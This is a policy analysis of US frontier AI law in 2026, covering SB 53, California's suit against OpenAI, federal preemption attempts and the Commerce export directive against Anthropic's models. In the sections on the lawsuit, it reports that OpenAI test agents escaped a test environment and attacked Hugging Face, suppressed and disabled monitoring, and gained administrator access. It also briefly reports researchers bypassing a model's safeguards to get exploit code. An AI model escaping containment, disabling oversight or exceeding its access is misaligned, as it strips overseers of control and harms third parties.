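For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework and kept its older policy as a voluntary document. This is sensible for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires. But SB 53 requires the company to follow only the compliance framework, so a stronger promise in the voluntary policy has legal force mainly under general laws against misleading the public.

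### A dispute over ambiguous wording

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group argued that the company's own framework called for additional safeguards before releasing a model with that rating. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law.

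OpenAI argued that the additional safeguards applied only to models that could also act with a certain degree of autonomy, which its tests had not found in this one. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode replied that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

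The case concerned safeguards on a model's behavior, but the same problem would arise with a promise about weights. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not a contract, and courts are often reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies, so a developer may benefit from its own poor drafting until a court decides.

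### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Fifteen states then demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

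California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that the company did not follow its own internal policies. The claim resembles one under SB 53, but it can cover misleading statements outside the framework, such as those in a blog post. The law also lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

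The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. If a court agreed, it could order the company to add safeguards whatever its documents said. Such an order would be closer to a security rule than anything in SB 53. But this theory is less certain, because courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law covers the dangers of modern products.

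The available remedies may explain which laws Bonta chose to sue under. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

The facts also fit SB 53's incident rules poorly, because loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In October, OpenAI reported a later discovery that may fit better. Agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it even if nobody was harmed.

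OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

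Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, an attorney general with subpoena power and a known incident to investigate still could not quickly find out what had happened, and an undisclosed breach of a security promise would be harder to find.

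According to the complaint, OpenAI's own agents obtained administrator-level access to critical company systems. A thief who wanted to copy weights would seek the same kind of access, though weight theft is not the main subject of the suit.

OpenAI also made security commitments in a binding agreement that Bonta obtained when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. They included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. A negotiated promise keeps a company from choosing its own standard, but this one did not prevent the July attack.

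Private groups have turned to the same general law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm from their models. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they must show that they lost money or property, which advocacy groups may find difficult.

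### What outside reviewers found

Some developers let outsiders read more than the public can. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check the redacted text, but METR has read it and can tell them whether it matters.

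Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In its March review, METR (2026) said it had received a revised version and expected Anthropic to update the public one to match. Outside reviewers can therefore see changes to a company's account before the public does.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers threats including misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi points to some unflattering details in the company's report, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

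A company that reports on itself decides what to leave out of the public version, so a redacted report can make its precautions look better than they are. Readers need an outside reviewer such as METR to tell them whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

### Trade secrets

Companies can also withhold information to protect their business. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, examined draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four would let a developer redact trade secrets, and Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, argued that this could defeat the bills' purpose.

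Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. A developer might invent an efficient safety test that a rival could copy after learning its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, so readers could not judge whether it worked. A developer might also redact embarrassing information that is arguably a trade secret, and nobody would test that claim unless the redaction reached a court.

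Hattingh also warned that generous redaction rights would be hard to take back. The Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but could publish data the company submitted after that promise ended. The outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect. If states let AI developers redact every trade secret now, developers can later argue that they relied on that rule when they invested.

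Hattingh proposed two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the developer's plans for managing it. The second would have developers send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the developer's side and considering other ways to disclose the information. The developer would then publish the corrected document.

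The second change would help more with weight security. A developer can redact details of its defenses on cybersecurity grounds, and Hattingh's exception would still allow this. Developers should be able to withhold those details, because thieves could use them. But if the attorney general also reviewed those redactions, a public official would see what the company had promised. None of the three enacted laws contains either change.

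Developers may fight stricter disclosure in court. X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that it takes the company's trade secrets and compels it to speak. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj notes that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency rules. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the California law while the case continued, partly because X.AI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer challenging Hattingh's proposals would probably have to identify the specific secrets it could lose.

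### Would Illinois's audits close the gap?

Hattingh doubted that auditors would check trade-secret claims well. A developer chooses its own auditor, whose job is much broader than reviewing redactions, and deciding whether something is a trade secret takes legal evidence and argument. Illinois's final law does little to address these problems. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, but even if the auditor confirms that every redaction is proper, the public still doesn't get the information.

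Audits should work better for security promises. An auditor can count the people with access to the weights, look for stray copies and compare both with the framework, without settling any legal question about secrecy. This would address the main weakness in detection, that only insiders can see most breaches. The state would still receive a redacted report and have to trust the auditor's judgment of what counts as a material departure. Illinois's rules against financial interests and payment by result make that judgment more trustworthy, although an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the client.

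Annual audits could also weaken frameworks by giving developers a reason to remove precise promises, which an auditor could find them breaking. Developers have until January 2028 to remove them. Comparing the frameworks published in 2027 with those in force a year later would show whether they do.

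## How has the federal government tried to stop state AI laws?

Illinois's audits and California's penalties could end if the federal government overrode the statutes that established them. Since the spring of 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override or discourage such state laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, a policy plan, an executive order and a proposal for new legislation. None of these had displaced a state frontier AI law by December 2026. Congress can override state AI laws but has not passed a ban on them, and Trump, who has acted without Congress, has little power to override them alone.

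### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Congress has the power to do this because AI is sold across state lines. But Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions concern federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws does not meet that condition, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a requirement for receiving federal money.

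The money belonged to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. Cruz's version added $500 million, and he maintained that only this new money carried the moratorium condition. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the Commerce Department could also cancel grants it had already committed to states and attach the moratorium when it committed the money again. That would have put all $42.45 billion in the program at stake.

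The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, 40 state attorneys general had opposed it, although Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it. The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed, and in March 2026 Blackburn published her own draft bill to override conflicting state laws.

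California was still writing SB 53 at the time. If the moratorium had passed, the state would have had to choose between taking the broadband money and enforcing the Act before 2035.

### The AI Action Plan and the defense bill

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which suggested milder pressure. Agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's regulations before funding projects there. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The plan also accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws but did not define the term. Its recommendations overrode no state law, but the December executive order included the funding and FCC proposals with firmer instructions.

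In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Republican leaders then tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down. They could not gather enough support to include it, and Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, describes this attempt as even less successful than the first. Even as part of a popular bill, the moratorium still needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

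### What the executive order produced

Trump signed his order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It criticizes only one state law by name, a Colorado statute on discrimination by AI systems, and does not mention SB 53 or the theft of model weights. Its main instructions went to federal agencies, most of which had 90 days to act.

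| Task | Deadline | Legal power behind it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Courts can strike down unconstitutional or preempted laws | Created January 9; no reported suit against a frontier AI law |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Advisory only | No sign of publication |
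| Conditions on remaining broadband money | March 11, 2026 | The statute that created BEAD | Still missing in late September |
| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | The statute behind each grant | No reported loss of funds over a frontier AI law |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No statute cited in the order | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | Proposed July 1 |
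| Recommendation to Congress | None | Congress's power over interstate trade | Published in March |

The Commerce Department's failure to publish its list held up much of the rest of the federal effort. The FCC's deadline runs from the day the list appears, and the broadband conditions were supposed to penalize the states on it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that all three tasks due on March 11 were unfinished. There was still no list on June 22, according to a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). Compiling the list was also politically awkward because the White House had been pressing legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and a consistent list might have had to include some of those states.

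Trump required the list to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The frontier laws do not require altered outputs, but they compel disclosure, so Commerce could have tried to list them on the second ground. A rule requiring two people to approve every copy of a model's weights would fit neither category. Commerce could still have called such a rule onerous, but would have had to explain why.

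### Broadband money

The order threatened as much as $21 billion in BEAD money that states do not need for building networks and hoped to spend on things like mapping and helping people afford internet service. States on Commerce's list were to lose access to this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance days before the March deadline, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. In April the commerce secretary expected a plan within two months, and in June NTIA's head promised guidance "this summer". Neither the general guidance nor the notice on AI laws had appeared by September 29, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).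 Senators from both parties, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were asking for the money.

The administration has therefore held back this money from every state, whatever its AI laws. No state is reported to have lost its share because of a frontier AI law. A delay that affects all states alike gives none of them a reason to repeal their AI laws, although the threat of a later cutoff might. California accepted its main broadband grant in November 2026. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a dispute over the grant's terms, but the dispute concerns telephone and internet service rules.

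An agency's funding condition is also easier to challenge than one that Congress writes. Courts let Congress attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the money, while an agency can add only what its statute allows. The BEAD statute lets NTIA approve uses of the money that it considers necessary for the program's goals, but this discretion over what states buy is a weak basis for rejecting a state because of its AI laws. Trump's order tried to connect the two by telling Commerce to explain how a mix of state AI laws threatens broadband networks. Commerce would struggle to show this for SB 53, which does not make it harder to lay cable.

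### The two commissions

The FCC's task was the most closely related to the frontier laws, because it concerned a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would displace conflicting state laws. But the FCC's powers concern communications by wire and radio, which do not obviously include an AI company's risk assessments. The order cites statutes for the tasks it gives Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission but none for the FCC's. The FCC has not had to defend its authority because, without the list, its deadline has not started to run.

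The Federal Trade Commission released a proposed statement almost four months late. In its announcement, the commission (FTC, 2026) said that a company deceives customers if it presents its AI system as accurate while distorting the answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose. It said a state law that forced a company to do this would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The public had until July 31 to comment, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

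Moriarty, a former adviser at the commission, thinks the proposal barely argues for preemption. A company could obey both governments by telling customers that state law had shaped its system's answers, so the commission must rely on the theory that a state law can be invalid because it obstructs Congress's purposes. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that theory "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, told the commission that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had left in place. It also said the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough.

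Even if the commission is right, its theory would not affect SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, because a developer can comply with all three without changing any answer its model gives.

### The task force and the Colorado case

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force a day before the deadline. There is no report that it has sued over any of the three frontier laws. A separate Justice Department task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal enforcement on AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

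The closest thing to a court test began on April 9, 2026, when a private company, Elon Musk's xAI, sued to block the Colorado law that Trump had criticized. The law required safeguards against discrimination when AI helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. xAI said in its complaint that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

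The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

On the same day, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to pause the case. According to the motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement passed that session, until he had finished writing rules for it. A magistrate judge granted the request three days later. Colorado could not penalize violations from before a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or from the 14 days after it (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

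Colorado had consented to the pause, and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, so Jung overstates the court's role in writing that it "fully blocked enforcement". Jung also counts the pause as the task force's first victory, but it isn't certain that the task force handled the case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department did not mention the task force when it announced its intervention.

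Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law no longer requires risk-management programs and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system significantly influences an important decision about them, explain unfavorable results and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. The case was still open when Polis signed, though EPIC thought the replacement might leave xAI with little or nothing to challenge.

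The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and a working group had been preparing them since. The lawsuit probably made it more urgent for legislators to finish.

The Colorado case is a poor guide to what would happen to a frontier law. SB 53 does not concern how companies treat people of different races or sexes, so the department's equal protection argument would not apply. The department also could not rely on a 1964 civil rights statute that lets the attorney general join private suits alleging unequal treatment on those grounds, because the statute does not cover claims about interstate trade. Jung expects the department to have more difficulty in cases it brings alone. He also points out that each suit can challenge only one law, while states can keep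 passing new ones.

The department has also supported xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota, which had banned tools that turn pictures of real people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In August 2026 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On September 4, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

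### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026, the White House published its four-page recommendation that Congress pass a law to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Axios described the document as closer to a list of priorities than a detailed plan. It has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Several 2026 bills contain preemption clauses, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

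Trump's December order barred the drafters from proposing to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The drafters could add other exceptions.

These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so the task force may still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce may still put one on its list.

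The frontier laws fall outside the three named exceptions. The exception for data center infrastructure more naturally covers matters like where companies build data centers and how they get electricity, though a state that required physical protection for the buildings where developers keep model weights might argue that its rule qualified. The phrase "undue burdens" would not settle which frontier laws survive, because supporters of SB 53 consider its burdens light and opponents consider them excessive. Congress would have to define the phrase or leave its meaning to the courts.

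### Do state laws burden interstate trade too much?

Without a new federal law, opponents of the frontier statutes must rely mainly on the Constitution. Andreessen Horowitz's dormant Commerce Clause argument is strongest against rules on how companies develop models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If a state required months of extra testing before release, customers everywhere else would wait too. A state rule against using AI to defraud residents would have much less effect outside the state.

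In his order, Trump also objects that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision upholding California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, makes it hard to win a case on that objection alone. The producers lost even though most of the ban's cost fell on farmers outside California, which imports nearly all its pork.

The producers came close to winning on the usual comparison of burdens and benefits. Four justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and wanted lower courts to weigh it against the benefits. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed about the burden but thought judges could not compare economic costs with a moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to make such comparisons but did not think the producers had alleged a substantial burden.

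An AI developer with better evidence of cost might persuade a justice who reasoned as Sotomayor and Kagan did. It could also answer Barrett's objection by arguing that judges can compare costs with safety more easily than with morality. But that argument could help the state, because preventing deaths is a weighty benefit.

SB 53 would be hard to challenge this way because complying with it costs developers little. A state rule requiring SL4 protection would be easier to challenge.

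### Can a state compel developers to speak?

Free-speech objections are more dangerous for disclosure rules. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a commercial service, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. Much of the information in SB 53's transparency report, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, is of this kind.

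The frontier AI framework is harder to classify. A large developer must explain when it would consider a model capable of contributing to a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that. A challenger would probably cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case, the federal appeals court for California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories like hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

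California could answer that a framework describes a company's own tests and precautions, and that the state does not dictate the company's conclusions. It could also cite xAI's failure to block the state's training-data law in a preliminary ruling, which Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026. A developer with more specific evidence than xAI's might do better.

A security rule mostly avoids the First Amendment problem, because keeping weights on an isolated network is conduct rather than speech. A developer might object to the reports it had to send inspectors, but the state might keep the rule even if the developer won that argument. Disclosure rules, however, are safer under the Commerce Clause because they cost companies less. If a developer defeated SB 53 on free-speech grounds, legislators might turn to binding rules, which the industry has resisted more strongly.

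### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of preemption are right that frontier AI has a national market. A developer makes one decision about releasing a model, and a large state can influence that decision for people in other states, who never voted for its legislators. If several states set different standards, a company selling nationwide has to meet the strictest one, even if it is badly designed.

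Trump's order emphasizes the burden on start-ups, which may struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. This is a reasonable concern about AI laws in general, but it applies less to the three frontier laws because they exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

Conflicting duties are also still mostly a future risk. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework could satisfy all three states if it were detailed enough. Security rules could conflict more seriously. Two states might require different controls on the same server, or one might require a company to disclose details of its defenses that another required it to keep secret. Even if the rules were compatible, several teams of inspectors might examine the same weights, and each team would add people who know where the weak points are.

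The federal government also has intelligence and security expertise that states lack, and many state officials want it to do more. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Their request supports the view that states should not handle the problem alone, though asking for federal rules is not the same as asking Congress to override state ones.

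### The case against a ban with no replacement

These arguments support a federal rule, but the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws for ten years without imposing any federal duty on frontier developers. Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring reports to the government. If the moratorium had taken effect nationwide, no American law would have specifically required a frontier developer to publish its plans for catastrophic risks, report a critical safety incident or keep its promises about securing model weights.

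The moratorium would have left general laws against fraud and negligence in place, as its supporters could point out. California is relying on general laws in its suit against OpenAI, so they can be useful. But they mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they do not require a developer to describe its security.

Ten years is also a long time in AI, since OpenAI did not exist ten years before the Senate voted. Congress could have passed federal rules during the moratorium, but companies would have had less reason to support them. While states can legislate, a developer that wants one national rule has to offer something in return, such as federal audits or a security standard. Once Congress bars state laws, the developer can oppose any new requirement without giving up what it wanted.

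A ban would remove less current protection for model security than for disclosure, because no state requires developers to reach a particular level of security. Its larger effect would be to limit what states could do later. If a state legislature learned of a serious theft of model weights, it could not respond with a binding security rule, even if Congress did nothing.

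## What does the federal government do itself to keep models secure?

If Congress stopped states from writing security rules, developers would have to follow only the few federal ones that exist. The Trump administration has intervened often in frontier AI on security grounds, but mostly through voluntary agreements, requests and one export order that lasted 18 days. These measures mainly concern who may use a model and what officials know about its abilities, and deal very little with the theft of model weights.

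### Plans and laws on theft

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also proposed the measures against state laws, called for preventing advanced technologies from "being misused or stolen by malicious actors", as quoted by CSIS. The plan recommended that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies join CAISI in working with AI developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers and insiders. It also recommended technical standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. These recommendations set goals for federal agencies but did not require developers to secure their model weights.

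A month before the plan, House members from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The playbook would only be advice, but legislators could later draw on it to write a rule at SL4 or SL5. There is no sign that Congress passed the bill as a separate law, but it appears to have put a similar instruction to the NSA into the intelligence provisions of the annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025.

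Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 is the nearest thing to a binding federal security rule. It directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to apply them through its contracts. This resembles the second of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues rated, in which only suppliers to the government have duties. A developer can avoid the requirements by not selling to the department.

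### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on May 5, 2026, the administration announced more. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the new partners. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public.

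Under the agreements, the government learns early what a model can do. An evaluator who finds that a model can write working cyberattacks has good reason to want its weights secured, but the evaluation does not show whether they are. CAISI could ask a company about its defenses, though the company could refuse to answer. Early testing also slightly increases the risk of theft, because it gives more people access to an unreleased model.

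### The order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic made a restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human guidance. The release led administration officials to start considering reviews of such models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe".

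The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder than an earlier draft. The administration had shelved that draft after White House officials and industry objected that it might hurt innovation, according to the accounting firm EY. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the draft asked for 90 days of early access to advanced models. The final order asked for at most 30 days.

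In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump directed several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and assigned the NSA's director to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". He also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and choose those partners with officials.

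The policy statement in Trump's order mentions protecting intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the order's instructions require a developer to protect anything. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk precautions around covered models only as conditions on the government's own early access. Most of the other security instructions concern federal computer systems, hospitals, banks and utilities, which officials expected attackers to target with the new models.

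Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not stop agencies from using powers they hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### The export directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

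According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, any ability the directive blocked was still available from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

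Commerce relaxed the directive on June 26, letting a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and lifted it on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

The government kept some control after lifting the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company fell short, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). "Security risks" could include poorly guarded weights, but the whole dispute had been about what customers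 could get the model to do.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted under export control law, which lets it send a company a letter requiring a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Lawfare called this legal basis for the order "facially plausible," in contrast to that of the administration's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

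The difficulty is that the model stayed on Anthropic's servers. When a customer abroad types a request, those servers run the model, and only the answer crosses the border. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a pending bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that power now.

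Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy part of a model's ability without ever seeing its weights, by questioning it many times and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak, because the department's own rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. The order was also broader than its stated grounds. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

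Export law fits weights much better. The Harvard essay concludes that giving a foreign national access to them probably does count as releasing technology. In January 2025, its last month, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of certain weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The Trump administration then extended export law to cover customers who never have access to the weights. Even a firm export rule on weights would mostly restrict where a developer may send them, and would not by itself require the developer to secure them well.

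No court has decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 because it had employees in Canada who used Fable 5. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an announcement by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government can therefore send another such letter without facing a ruling against the first.

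### Does a release now need approval?

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, though some members of Congress want such a law. But the makers of the most capable models have reason to ask for approval anyway. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reported. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it more widely on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

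OpenAI had received no export letter itself, but it had watched a competitor lose a product overnight, and a company in that position may treat a request much like an order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, similarly argues that without a common standard each company must negotiate alone, and that a company already in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse.

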